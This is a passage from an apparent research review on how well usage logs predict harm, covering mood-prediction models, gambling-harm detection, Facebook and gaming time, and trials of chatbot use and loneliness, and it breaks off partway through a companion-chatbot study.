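Many of these studies report R² or a similar measure, which a model can raise just by predicting each person's average every day, as in the example of Joan and her cheerful neighbour. The size of this increase follows from the definition of R².

A model that knows only people's averages gets all of the between-person variance in mood right and none of the within-person variance. Its squared errors therefore add up to the within-person part:

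R² = 1 − within ÷ (between + within) = between ÷ (between + within)

A model that always predicts each person's average has an R² equal to the between-person share of the variance. Ana, Ben and Cleo, the invented chatbot users, have average distress scores of 2, 4 and 7, which gives a between-person variance of about 4.22. Their daily swings of half a point either way add a within-person variance of 0.25. The model's R² is therefore 4.22 ÷ 4.47, or 0.94, even though its predictions don't show when Cleo had a bad evening.

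Real people are less tidy, and the between-person share in studies of mood is often nearer to a half. An R² of 0.5 can then mean that a model knows nothing about any particular day. If it also explains a share *w* of the within-person variance, and *s* is the between-person share, then

R² = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *w*

With *s* at 0.50, a model that reaches an R² of 0.54 explains 0.04 ÷ 0.50, or 8%, of the daily ups and downs.

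The UCLA study fits this pattern. Lasting differences between students accounted for about 42% of the variance in depression scores. When scored across all students at once, the pooled model had an R² below 5%, and adding personal baselines raised this to between 30% and 46%. The baselines alone would produce roughly the same R², although the comparison can't be exact because the students' averages shifted during treatment.

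Such a model is of little use to a company even for finding out who is unwell. The company can only learn a user's average by asking her many times how she feels, and if it has done that, it already knows whether she is unwell without looking at her usage log.

### The same students in training and testing

Phanord and colleagues' study is valuable because it scored the same models in several ways. They followed 24 students at the University of Colorado Boulder for up to a year. Each afternoon the students rated their sadness, interest, happiness, irritability and stress from 0 to 100, while an iPhone app recorded their movements and phone use. After discarding days with too little data, the researchers had 2,786 student-days, or about 116 per student.

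The ranges below run from the outcome that each model predicted worst to the one it predicted best.

| Model | R² over everyone's held-out days together | R² under a stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled, behaviour only | 0.14 to 0.38 | −0.11 to 0.01 (students new to the model) |
| Pooled, behaviour and identity | 0.18 to 0.49 | |
| Pooled, identity only | 0.17 to 0.50 | |
| Personal, with behaviour | 0.22 to 0.54 | −0.16 to −0.06 (within each student's test days) |
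| Personal, no behaviour | 0.16 to 0.50 | −0.08 to −0.04 (within each student's test days) |

The pooled model with behaviour alone appears to explain up to 38% of the variance when the researchers shuffled all the days before setting some aside for testing. When they held out whole students instead, it did no better than guessing the average for everyone, and usually worse. Shuffling meant that the model had already trained on other days from the students it was tested on, and a flexible algorithm can use those days to identify students by their behaviour and predict their usual mood. For example, if one student unlocks her phone 140 times a day, rarely goes far from home and is usually cheerful, the model can learn to predict high happiness whenever it encounters that combination of behaviours.

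Shuffling can also make a model look more accurate than it would be in real use, even if it is only used on people whose data it was trained on. Moods on neighbouring days tend to be alike, and a model tested on a Wednesday may have been trained on data from the next day, which a real detector would not have. The UCLA researchers avoided this by training on a person's earlier days and testing on later ones.

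The failure on new students is also weak evidence against pooled models in general, because with whole students held out, the model had only about 20 people to learn from. It also had to predict each new student's usual happiness as well as which days were better or worse than usual. The Dutch study removed each student's average beforehand, and its pooled models, trained on about 180 students, had weak but mostly positive predictive performance on new students. A pooled model may therefore fail to predict a new user's usual mood but still give a little information about which of their days are bad.

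The two rows with identity show that, in this study, behaviour added almost nothing to predictions once the model had each participant's identity. A model given only a participant number scored between 0.17 and 0.50, and adding 21 measures of sleep, movement and phone use left that range almost unchanged. Without the identity-only model, a reader might have taken 0.49 as good evidence that phone data can predict daily happiness.

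The personal models had the lowest errors. For irritability, their typical error was 15.4 points, compared with 16.1 for the pooled model given students' identities and 16.8 for the one without them. The personal models' best R² across all students was 0.54, but personal models with no behavioural data, which predicted each student's average, reached 0.50. By the formula above, behaviour accounted for at most about 8% of that outcome's daily variation.

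Within each student's own test days, even this small gain disappeared. An R² of zero here means predicting as accurately as if the student's average over those test days were used as the prediction for each day. That average isn't available in advance, which is why even the personal models without behaviour scored slightly below zero. Adding behaviour lowered their scores further.

Including behaviour improved predictions under one scoring method and worsened them under the other. One likely reason is that adding up everyone's errors gives most weight to students whose moods swing a lot, while averaging R² gives equal weight to very steady students, for whom even small errors are large relative to their changes in mood. The personal models also had little data. The researchers split each student's days in half for training and testing, so a typical model had to learn the effects of 21 measures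 from about 58 days.

### Adolescents' written answers

Text is closer to the data a chatbot company has. *Using Natural Language Processing to Track Negative Emotions in the Daily Lives of Adolescents* (Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) compared pooled and person-specific models for 97 people aged 12 to 18 in the Boston area. (A different Fisher led the 2018 study of correlations within and between people.) Several times a day, the adolescents rated how sad, angry and nervous they felt from 0 to 4, and wrote a sentence or two about what they had been thinking and about the best and worst moments since the last survey.

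The researchers turned the 7,680 sets of answers into numbers in three ways. They counted words in categories such as family or work, grouped words that tend to occur together into topics, and asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to rate the writer's emotions. They then trained two algorithms on these numbers. A random forest combines many decision trees and can pick up complicated patterns, while an elastic net is a kind of linear model that shrinks or drops the less useful predictors. These were the results for the average of the three emotions:

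| Model | R² over everyone together | Mean R² within a person | Mean error within a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled random forest | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| Pooled elastic net | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.61 |
| Personal random forests | | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| Personal elastic nets | | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4's ratings alone | | 0.10 | 0.85 |

Across all the emotions, the pooled models' R² was between 0.11 and 0.38 when the researchers scored all the adolescents together, but only between 0.06 and 0.11 when they scored each one separately. The random forest looked more than twice as good as the elastic net when everyone was scored together, but had no advantage within individuals. One would expect this if the random forest had learned to identify particular writers, or at least types of writer, and to predict how unhappy they usually are.

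The personal models had the same R² within a person as the pooled ones but smaller errors. This is possible because R² in this study, as in the UCLA study, is the square of the correlation between predicted and reported mood, and constant errors don't affect a correlation. If a model predicts exactly one point too high for a girl every time, its predictions still correlate perfectly with her ratings. So the personal models were probably better at predicting each adolescent's usual level and range of mood, but no better at telling bad moments from good ones. A squared correlation also can't be negative, and it would be high even for a model whose predictions consistently rose when mood fell.

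The pooled models worked for more people. With the random forest, the pooled models' predictions correlated significantly with reported mood for 53 adolescents, compared with 42 for the personal models. With the elastic net, the counts were 56 and 47. Fisher and colleagues suggest a trade-off. A personal model can learn that one boy feels worse when he writes about work, but it has only about 80 answers to learn from, while a pooled model can find many weak patterns that most people share.

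GPT-4's own ratings followed the adolescents' ups and downs in mood about as well as a model built for each of them, even though nobody had trained it on their mood scores. Its errors were large, perhaps partly because the researchers had it rate emotions from 1 to 5 while the adolescents used 0 to 4. A newer model might do better.

The researchers found a significant correlation for between 91% and 95% of the adolescents by choosing the best of at least nine models for each person after seeing the results. Some of these correlations could be due to chance. If nine models were all useless and their errors were independent, at least one would still pass a 5% significance test for 37% of people (1 − 0.95⁹). The effect of chance is smaller here because the real models overlapped, but a company couldn't select models this way, since it would have to choose each user's model before seeing the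 results.

An R² of 0.10 within a person is also only slightly better than guessing that person's average. The task was easier than predicting from a chatbot log, because the surveys asked the adolescents directly about the most stressful part of their day.

### How many days does a personal model need?

In *Using Machine Learning to Derive Just-In-Time and Personalized Predictors of Stress*, Rozet, Kronish and colleagues (2019) compared person-specific and pooled models on larger and larger training sets. They followed 77 healthy adults in New York for up to a year. Each evening the participants rated the day's stress from 0 to 10. The models predicted whether that rating was above the person's median, using the weather, data from a Fitbit wristband and the stress ratings of the previous three days.

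| Average training days per person | Accuracy of predicting the person's median | Accuracy of personal decision trees | Accuracy of a pooled elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 65% | 61% | 73% |
| 22 | 64% | 63% | 72% |
| 27 | 69% | 63% | 77% |
| 33 | 67% | 66% | 78% |
| 38 | 72% | 74% | 78% |
| 43 | 73% | 75% | 78% |

With a month of data or less, the personal models did worse than always predicting the person's median. They passed that baseline at about 38 days but still did worse than the pooled model at 43 days. Three of the five pooled models beat the personal models' 75%, including a random forest at 78%. The paper's abstract compares the 75% with the 72% of one pooled neural network, which makes the personal models look better than pooled ones.

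The personal models' accuracy rose to 85% for people with more than 50 days of training data and was 86% for those with more than 100 valid days. Rozet and colleagues conclude that a service could start with a pooled model and switch to a personal one after enough days. The plan is sensible, but there is little evidence for when to switch. Only nine people had at least 100 valid days. The pooled models' published accuracy covers all participants, so it is unclear how well a pooled model would have done for people with long records, who may have been easier to predict.

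People who keep answering surveys for months may differ from those who stop, and a person may stop answering when they are doing worst. In this study, the average stress rating was 2.9 after three days of complete answers and 3.6 after three days with no answers. A personal model learns mostly from periods when someone is well enough to answer, so it has less data from the periods when a harm detector is needed most.

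How well a personal model predicts depends on how much the person's ratings vary and what it has to predict, as well as on the number of days of data. Someone whose stress barely changes gives a model little to learn from, even in a year of ratings, while someone with large, regular swings may be predictable after six weeks. Depression that lifts slowly over months is easier to track than stress that comes and goes within an afternoon, because a personal model can learn the direction of a slow change from a few well-spaced scores.

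### When personal models are better

Personal models predict a person's actual score better than pooled models do, provided the researchers already have many of that person's answers. Simpler methods can achieve much of this advantage. Adding personal baselines to a pooled model gives part of it, and so does predicting that each person will give their usual answer.

The case for also giving each person separate slopes is strongest for depression during treatment. In the UCLA study, personal models outperformed the pooled model with personal baselines on the same students and the same later days, and this advantage didn't come entirely from the smooth curves. The evidence is limited, though, because it comes from one study of students who were mostly improving. It would be worth repeating the study with people whose depression is getting worse.

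For momentary stress and everyday mood, the evidence favours either pooled models or neither type. Among the Dutch students, pooled models tracked changes in stress slightly better than personal ones. Among the adolescents, the two types tracked changes in mood about equally well. In the Colorado study, behaviour data didn't improve the personal models' predictions on a student's own test days. The comparison gave opposite results for drinking and unhealthy eating. A pooled model is the safer choice when a person has given fewer than about 40 daily answers, and a hybrid is reasonable if they keep answering.

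A different scoring rule would change which model wins in most of these comparisons. To test whether a model can detect that someone is getting worse, researchers should train it on earlier days, test it on later ones, score each person separately, and compare the result with guessing that person's own recent average. A personal model that beats this guess has learned something from behaviour, while one that only has a high R² across everyone may have learned little more than who is usually unhappy.

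## What have logs from social media, games and gambling shown about harm?

Researchers linked questionnaire answers to logs from gambling sites, Facebook and video games before they did so with chatbots. Nearly all of these studies use pooled models or compare groups of users. Researchers can identify people with gambling problems moderately well from betting records, but the hours people spend on Facebook or in a game are only very weakly related to their wellbeing.

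### Betting records

Online gambling companies record every bet, deposit and withdrawal. At least 11 European countries expect them, through laws or legal principles, to watch for customers in trouble (Marionneau, Ristolainen and Roukka, 2025, *Duty of care, data science, and gambling harm*). To train a model to do this, researchers need to know which players have a gambling problem, and they often use the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI) to find out. Its nine questions include whether the player has returned to try to win back lost money and whether gambling has caused financial problems. Each answer scores from 0 to 3, and a total of 8 or more indicates problem gambling.

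Auer and Griffiths (2022), in *Using artificial intelligence algorithms to predict self-reported problem gambling*, used the PGSI answers of 945 players at a European online casino, 26% of whom scored 8 or more. They summarized each player's previous 30 days of gambling, trained a random forest on 80% of the players and tested it on the rest, where it had an AUROC of 0.73.

The problem gamblers had actually gambled less that month than the other players:

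| Average over the previous 30 days | PGSI of 8 or more | PGSI below 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Money deposited | €432 | €631 |
| Money bet | €3,253 | €7,032 |
| Days with gambling | 5.8 | 8.3 |
| Result per gambling day | €68 lost | €4 won |
| Deposits per session | 1.41 | 1.04 |
| Sessions that ended with under €5 in the account | 78% | 65% |
| Players who took a break by locking themselves out | 46% | 12% |

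The likely explanation is that almost half of the problem gamblers had blocked their own access for part of the month (last row). When they did play, they lost more, topped up their accounts more often and were more likely to play until the money was gone.

The 26% figure is weak evidence about casino customers in general. Players had to find the questionnaire in the site's "Responsible Gaming" section, and people worried about their gambling are probably more likely to look there.

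### Patterns matter more than totals

Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues (2024), in *Using Artificial Intelligence Algorithms to Predict Self-Reported Problem Gambling*, tested how well the amount of money players deposit predicts self-reported problem gambling by itself. They ranked 1,743 casino players from Britain, Canada and Spain by their deposits over 30 days. The AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.55, depending on the country, which is about the same as guessing. One reason is that some people can easily afford to gamble $1,000 a month while others can't afford $100, and betting logs don't include players' salaries.

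Auer and Griffiths (2026), in *Using Machine-Learning Algorithms to Predict Self-Reported Problem Gambling*, also concluded that amounts of money add nothing to measures of behaviour, based on 963 customers of a North American site. But their comparison seems to be flawed, because their larger model has all the variables of the smaller one plus the amounts of money, yet fits worse. That shouldn't happen if they fitted both to the same data in the standard way. Amounts lost or bet per day were also among the most useful variables in the random forests of both their studies. The amount per day or per session may therefore be a better predictor than the total, which is probably a poor one.

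The best predictors in these logs are close to being symptoms. A player who makes four deposits in one evening is quite possibly trying to win back lost money, which is an item on the PGSI. A player who locks himself out of the site may be telling the company that he has a problem. Some researchers have therefore trained models to predict these lockouts instead of questionnaire scores, but people also lock themselves out for other reasons. Hopfgartner and colleagues cite a study of 7,732 players who locked themselves out, half of whom had gambled on the site for less than a week.

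### How accurate are the gambling models?

The highest published AUROC in the table below, 0.84, comes from Murch and colleagues, who matched the PGSI answers of 9,145 adults in Quebec to their previous 12 months of activity on the province's gambling site. Hopfgartner and colleagues suspect that inactive players made the task easier. A single bet in those 12 months was enough to be included, so many low scorers had probably stopped playing long before the survey, and a model could separate them from problem gamblers using recent activity alone. That wouldn't help a company much, because it has no reason to contact people who have already stopped playing.

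*Development and validation of a prediction model for online gambling problems* (Perrot and colleagues, 2022) studied two groups of French gamblers. *Predicting problem gambling among online sports and race bettors* (Heirene, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied customers of two Australian sites.

| Players | Number | Length of log | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec, lottery, casino and sports | 9,145 | 12 months | 0.84 |
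| France, poker, horse racing and sports | 8,172 | 4 months | 0.72 to 0.82 |
| France, lotteries and scratch cards | 5,404 | 4 months | 0.63 to 0.76 |
| North America, excluding lottery-only players | 963 | 30 days | 0.79 |
| Australia, sports and horse racing | 1,470 | 30 days | 0.74 to 0.75 |
| Europe, casino | 945 | 30 days | 0.73 |
| Britain, Canada and Spain, casino | 1,743 | 30 days | 0.65 to 0.72 |

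These models are better at finding severe problems than mild ones. Among the French poker players and sports bettors, the model correctly identified 85% of problem gamblers and 84% of people with no problem, but only 12% of those at moderate risk. A warning would probably do the most good at moderate risk, before the player has lost a lot of money.

In Australia, six months of records predicted no better than 30 days. Asking customers how satisfied they were with their gambling helped much more. Together, that question and one about how many betting accounts they held raised the AUROC to 0.85. Part of the gain may come from asking about the same thing twice, since people whose gambling causes them problems are unlikely to be satisfied with it. Even so, asking two short questions would be far easier for a company than collecting months of extra data.

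A model with a decent AUROC can still raise many false alarms. According to the University of Sydney's summary of the Australian study, only 33% to 50% of the customers the models flagged were at high risk. In Auer and Griffiths's 2026 study, the figure for the model with the best AUROC was 23%, although they tested it on only about 190 players.

The questionnaire answers may be unreliable. Hopfgartner and colleagues started with 6,352 players and discarded the nearly three quarters who answered the nine questions in under a minute. Many of the discarded players had given the same extreme answer to every question.

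Marionneau and colleagues reviewed 31 academic studies and found that most models detect harm that has already happened. Those that made forecasts usually covered only the next day. Nearly all the studies also added up each player's records over a month or more, so they could help identify who has a problem but not when a player started to get worse. Five of the 31 studies declared direct funding from the gambling industry, and another 12 declared no funding but reported industry connections.

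### Do the models work elsewhere?

Hopfgartner and colleagues trained models on players from two countries and tested them on the third. They then trained models on data from all three and tested those on held-out players. These are the AUROCs of the best of five algorithms in each case:

| Tested on players from | Without that country's data | With that country's data |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.66 | 0.72 |
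| Britain | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Spain | 0.61 | 0.65 |

The models still worked somewhat in a new country. Local data seemed to help, but how much is uncertain. The study included only 105 Canadians, with about 30 in the held-out group, and one algorithm's AUROC for Canada fell from 0.59 to 0.48 when the researchers added Canadian data. Britain supplied 74% of the players, so leaving it out also meant training on far fewer people. Picking the best of five algorithms after seeing the results makes all six figures a little too high.

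Using one company's model at another may be harder, because sites offer different games and attract different customers. The cross-country study didn't test this. Ghaharian and colleagues, whose work is in Marionneau's review, compared customers of two gambling brands, but they grouped people by how they paid and didn't predict who would report a problem.

Models seem to keep working for some time within one company. *Development and 30-Month Revalidation of a Machine Learning System* describes a second survey of 11,258 people on the Quebec site, two and a half years after the first, and concludes that such systems can be stable in practice.

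A new Dutch model could make it easier to compare gambling companies. The University of Amsterdam's *Open source model provides new insight into risky gambling behaviour* (2026) says researchers trained it on data that included every bet at 13 online casinos over two years. They got the data through a law that requires casinos to share it for independent research. The Dutch gambling regulator put the model on its website in August 2026 and can compare the model's risk scores with the casinos' own. Independent checks matter because, according to the French regulator, about 60% of online casinos' revenue comes from excessive gamblers. The announcement gives no accuracy figures, so it isn't yet clear whether more data has improved the predictions.

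### Time on Facebook

The nearest equivalent for social media is *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use* (2019), by the Facebook employees Cheng, Burke and Goetz Davis. They surveyed 20,505 American users and linked their answers to four weeks of server logs. They counted use as problematic if a person reported serious harm from Facebook, for example to sleep, work or relationships, and also reported either very little control over their time on the site or great concern about missing posts. About 3.1% of users met this definition. Facebook acknowledged in its *Measurement Strategy for Problematic Use* (2021) that neither companies nor academics agree on how to measure problematic use.

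The researchers compared people with and without problematic use who were similar in age, gender, number of friends and time since joining. The problem group spent 21.6% more time on Facebook and sent 62.7% more messages. They also had a larger share of their sessions between midnight and 4 a.m., and were 2.6 times as likely to have temporarily deactivated their accounts. They spent a smaller share of their time on the News Feed than other users did, contrary to the stereotype of endless scrolling.

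Cheng and colleagues didn't test how well the logs could identify individual users, but their results allow a rough estimate. The two groups' average time on Facebook differed by *d* = 0.28 standard deviations. If time follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, then

AUROC = Φ(*d* ÷ √2) = Φ(0.20) = 0.58

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Ranking users by time would therefore be only slightly better than guessing. A model that combined several measures should do better, but none of the other differences in the study was larger than this one.

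Other results show why time spent on Facebook is a weak sign of problematic use. Women in the sample spent 16% more time on the site than men, but men were 1.4 times as likely to report problematic use. People with problematic use also rated their time on the site as more valuable than other users did. People who had recently gone through a breakup were 2.4 times as likely to report problematic use. A breakup might lead someone to message friends late at night and also to feel that their life, including their Facebook use, is out of control.

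Ernala, Burke and colleagues (2022), in *Mindsets Matter*, found a small negative correlation between time on Facebook and wellbeing. More time was associated with lower wellbeing among people who thought Facebook was bad, so the relationship depended partly on a belief that usage logs don't record.

### Hours of play

Game publishers can measure playing time precisely, which matters because players' own estimates are inaccurate. *Video game play is positively correlated with well-being* (Johannes, Vuorre and Przybylski, 2021) combined playing records from Electronic Arts and Nintendo with surveys of 518 players of *Plants vs. Zombies: Battle for Neighborville* and 2,756 players of *Animal Crossing: New Horizons*. In both games, people who played more reported slightly higher wellbeing. This correlation doesn't show that playing made them happier, since contented people may have more time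 or energy for games.

In a larger study, *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being*, Vuorre, Johannes and colleagues (2022) followed 38,935 players of seven games for six weeks and asked about their wellbeing three times. They couldn't distinguish the effect of playing time from zero, and concluded that any effect was probably too small for players to notice.

This is good evidence that a pooled model could predict almost nothing about wellbeing from hours of play alone. It is weaker evidence that games harm nobody, because it concerns only the average player. Vuorre and colleagues recommend studying what happens during play and which players react differently.

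### Does social media affect each adolescent differently?

Experience-sampling studies of adolescents have mostly found no average link between social media use and mood at the same moment, according to *Bidirectional Associations of Adolescents' Momentary Social Media Use and Negative Emotions*. In *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent*, Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues (2020) argued that these averages hide large differences between adolescents. They questioned Dutch adolescents six times a day for a week and analysed 2,155 reports. After passive use, such as scrolling through others' posts, 46% of the adolescents felt better, 44% felt no different and 10% felt worse.

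The main objection is that a week of reports gives a very noisy estimate for each person. Suppose every adolescent has the same true correlation of 0.10 between scrolling and feeling good, and answers all 42 surveys. The typical error, using the earlier formula for mood and worry, is (1 − 0.10²) ÷ √42, or about 0.15. If researchers call estimates above 0.10 "better" and those below −0.10 "worse", about 50% of these identical adolescents will fall in the first group, 10% in the second and 40% in between, purely by chance.

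Those shares are close to the published ones partly because of the numbers chosen for the example. A multilevel model also reduces the problem by pulling uncertain estimates towards the group average. Still, the example shows that sorting people into groups isn't enough to establish that they react differently.

A better test is to measure the same people twice. *Changing or stable?* used two rounds of experience sampling and found that the effect on each adolescent's wellbeing in the first round correlated at only 0.11 with the effect in the second. The average effect was close to zero both times. The researchers interpret the low correlation as a sign that the effects really changed, and note that the adolescents' average wellbeing stayed stable.

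Noise could produce the same result. If the estimates are equally reliable in both rounds,

observed correlation = true stability × reliability

where reliability is the share of the variation in the estimates that reflects real differences between people. A correlation of 0.11 could mean that the effects never changed but had a reliability of 0.11, or that the researchers measured them well and they changed almost completely. Splitting each round into odd and even days and comparing the two halves would help to separate these explanations. Either way, a company couldn't use an estimate from the first round to decide which adolescents to protect in the second.

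### Are chatbots more like casinos or Facebook?

A casino's logs can show that a customer lost €2,000 last night. That loss is a harm in itself, even if the logs can't show whether she can afford it. Whether an hour on Facebook or in a game is harmful depends partly on what it replaced, which could be sleep or an hour of television.

Chatbot telemetry is more like Facebook's than like betting records, because it doesn't record losses. The people who struggle to control their chatbot use may also be the ones who value it most, as Cheng and colleagues found for Facebook. A model that has only chatbot telemetry will therefore probably perform more like one based on Facebook time than one based on betting records.

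The text of the conversations could narrow this gap. A user who writes that he has tried and failed to stop chatting three times this week has described a symptom, much as a gambler's repeated deposits reveal one. But someone who depends on a chatbot may never mention it in the conversations, whereas chasing losses at an online casino always leaves a record.

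## How differently does chatbot use affect different people?

Chatbot users clearly differ in how lonely or depressed they are, but it is much harder to show that chatbots affect them differently. The main trials have found average effects that are small or too small to detect. In one trial, the effect depended on how long people had been using their ChatGPT account. None of the trials measured the effect on any single person.

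### Average, subgroup and individual effects

The effect of a chatbot on one person is the difference between two outcomes:

individual effect = outcome with the chatbot − outcome without it

Here are four invented users and their PHQ-8 scores, where a positive effect means that the chatbot made the person more depressed.

| User | Chats mostly | Score with the chatbot | Score without it | Effect |
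|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dev | at night | 14 | 10 | +4 |
| Ella | at night | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Finn | by day | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| Gita | by day | 9 | 11 | −2 |

The *average effect* is zero, even though the chatbot harms Dev. A *subgroup effect* is the average effect among people who share some feature, and here it is +2 for night users and −2 for day users. A company that knew the subgroup effects would know better where to look for harm, but it would still be wrong about how the chatbot affects Ella.

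The table also shows why a user's current state is a poor guide to how the chatbot affects them. When both use the chatbot, Gita is more depressed than Ella because she started out more depressed, even though the chatbot is helping her and has no effect on Ella.

Researchers never see both scores for the same person. A randomized trial can estimate each column's average, either for everyone or separately for night and day users, but it can't fill in Dev's missing score.

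### Do heavy users get worse, or do struggling people use more?

The best-known trial comes from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to nine groups, one for each combination of chatbot (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and conversation type (open-ended, personal or non-personal). They measured loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

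Fang and colleagues posted the first version of the paper in March 2025. Its abstract reported that voice chatbots initially seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, that this advantage faded with heavy use, and that personal conversations slightly increased loneliness. The current abstract reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions, so anyone who cites the trial as evidence that voice chatbots reduce loneliness is relying on a claim that is no longer in the abstract.

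The trial could still have missed small effects. With about 327 people using each kind of chatbot, the margin of error for a difference between two kinds is about 1.96 × √(2 ÷ 327), or 0.15 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's starting scores would narrow it somewhat.

The other main finding is that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. Starting loneliness strongly predicted final loneliness, and daily minutes of use added a small association. It is easy to misjudge how small, because the two coefficients have different units. Suppose that each extra point of starting loneliness adds 0.9 points to the final score, and each extra minute a day adds 0.01. Starting loneliness then seems to matter 90 times as much. But if people typically differ by 0.8 points in starting loneliness and by 10 minutes in daily use, the fair comparison is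 between 0.72 points and 0.10 points, which is a ratio of about seven. (These numbers are invented.)

Adjusting for starting loneliness doesn't show that the extra minutes made people lonelier, either. If a man's relationship ends in the second week, the breakup could lead him to chat more and also leave him lonelier at the end of the month, and the adjustment wouldn't account for that. Cathy Mengying Fang herself warned against concluding that more use necessarily has bad consequences, according to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness*. She noted that the trial had no comparison group of people who didn't use chatbots.

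Comparing people who made different choices can mislead. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a British trial in which 2,302 people talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Eight groups asked for advice about health, careers or relationships, and a ninth chatted about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, wellbeing had improved more among people who had followed the advice than among those who hadn't. But the difference was at least as large in the hobby group, between people who had followed the chatbot's suggestions and those who hadn't, so it is weak evidence that the advice was good. Perhaps people who act on suggestions would have felt better anyway.

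Following people for longer makes the order of events clearer. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people chat with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. They measured how intensively people used the chatbots, whether they used them for companionship, and how much they confided in them. None of the three was directly linked to wellbeing a year later, once the researchers accounted for earlier wellbeing and later use. Users one standard deviation above average on any of these measures later scored only 0.03 or 0.04 standard deviations lower on wellbeing, a difference well within what chance could produce.

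The paper's title nevertheless states that sustained companionship predicts lower wellbeing. This refers to an indirect link of −0.02 to −0.03. People who used the chatbots heavily at the start tended to do so a year later, and heavy users at that point had lower wellbeing. But later use and wellbeing were measured in the same survey, so the result would look the same if unhappy people were turning to chatbots. The explanation that chatbots replace human company has the same weakness, because all of its figures come from one survey. More intensive users spent less time with people in person (−0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher wellbeing (0.14). Multiplying the two gives an indirect link of about −0.02.

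Nearly 60% of the original participants had left the recruitment website by the time of the second survey. Heavy users and people with higher wellbeing were also less likely to return. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this statistically, but no correction can recover the outcomes of the heavy users who did not return.

More surveys per person help to show whether isolation precedes chatbot use, follows it, or both. The psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times over a year. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. Increased use also tended to precede greater isolation. With a broader measure of social connection, feeling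 disconnected still predicted later chatbot use, but chatbot use didn't predict feeling more disconnected.

Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is firmer than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier, because the first finding held for both measures. Both results are averages over everyone in the study. Three or four surveys from one person are far too few to show whether that person is among those whose isolation grows after heavy use, or whether such a group exists.

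### What happens when people stop?

Researchers can avoid the problem of self-selection by paying people to stop using chatbots. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked whether participants had sent messages to ChatGPT from other devices.

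Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations compared with one day without it. If everybody's loneliness fell by this amount, a random person from the two-week group would be less lonely than a random person from the one-day group 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The average would be the same if one person in ten became one standard deviation less lonely and nobody else changed.

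The two-week group also saw more people in person and reported more social support. The researchers found no significant effect on mood or broader wellbeing. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered the follow-up survey.

Unequal dropout could have biased the estimate. About 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group, who had much less money at stake. The estimate would be too large if the people who left the one-day group had become less lonely than those who stayed. To explain the whole effect, the extra 12% who left would have had to improve by about 0.7 standard deviations more than those who stayed (0.10 × 86 ÷ 12). That seems unlikely, but a smaller difference could explain part of the effect.

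The trial's most useful result for prediction is that the benefit of stopping was larger for people who had had their ChatGPT accounts longer. The interaction with account age was −0.109, so if Zhao and colleagues measured account age in standard deviations, the effect of stopping was about −0.21 for someone one standard deviation above the average and close to zero for someone one standard deviation below. Because people with old and new accounts were equally likely to be assigned to either group, this is evidence that the effect itself differed, not just where people started.

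This result doesn't show that years of use made people more sensitive, because early adopters may differ from later ones in their jobs or personalities. This matters less for prediction, since a company knows the age of every account and could use it as a predictor without knowing why it works. But the result has a p-value of 0.021 and comes from one experiment, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

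Daily minutes of use, however, made no detectable difference to the effect (0.002). If chatting caused loneliness in proportion to the time spent, the heaviest users should have gained most from stopping. This is a reason to doubt that the link between heavy use and loneliness in the OpenAI and MIT trial reflects harm from time spent chatting. But the uncertainty was probably about as large as for account age, so a difference of around 0.09 in either direction would still be possible. People also estimated their own minutes, and those estimates may be poor.

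When Zhao and colleagues asked the two-week group how their social interactions had changed, 42% of the answers described an improvement, 42% little or no change, and 9% a worse or mixed experience. These percentages don't show how many people AI had been hurting, not affecting or helping, because people's social lives vary anyway and the researchers analysed these answers only for the group that stopped using AI. The trial also excluded anyone who wouldn't give up AI for $40 a week, which may have kept out the most dependent users.

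### Do vulnerable users react differently?

Many studies that sort users into types describe how those users differ to begin with, not how chatbot use affects them. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) sorted 467 people who used AI socially into five profiles, from those who treated it as a tool to those who felt intimately bonded with it. People in the more bonded profiles felt more cared for and connected in the relationship, but the profiles were only weakly related to loneliness. Each person was surveyed only once, so the study can't show whether the chatbot changed anyone. The profiles also run from least to most bonded, so they may be divisions of a continuum more than separate kinds of user.

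Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Her*, came closer by following people's moods as they chatted. They built a service modelled on Character.AI, and 102 experienced users of companion chatbots chatted on it for seven days, then went seven days without it. Participants reported their mood with emojis three times a day, at their first login and after each of two five-minute chats. They also took the PHQ-8 at the start, after one week and after two.

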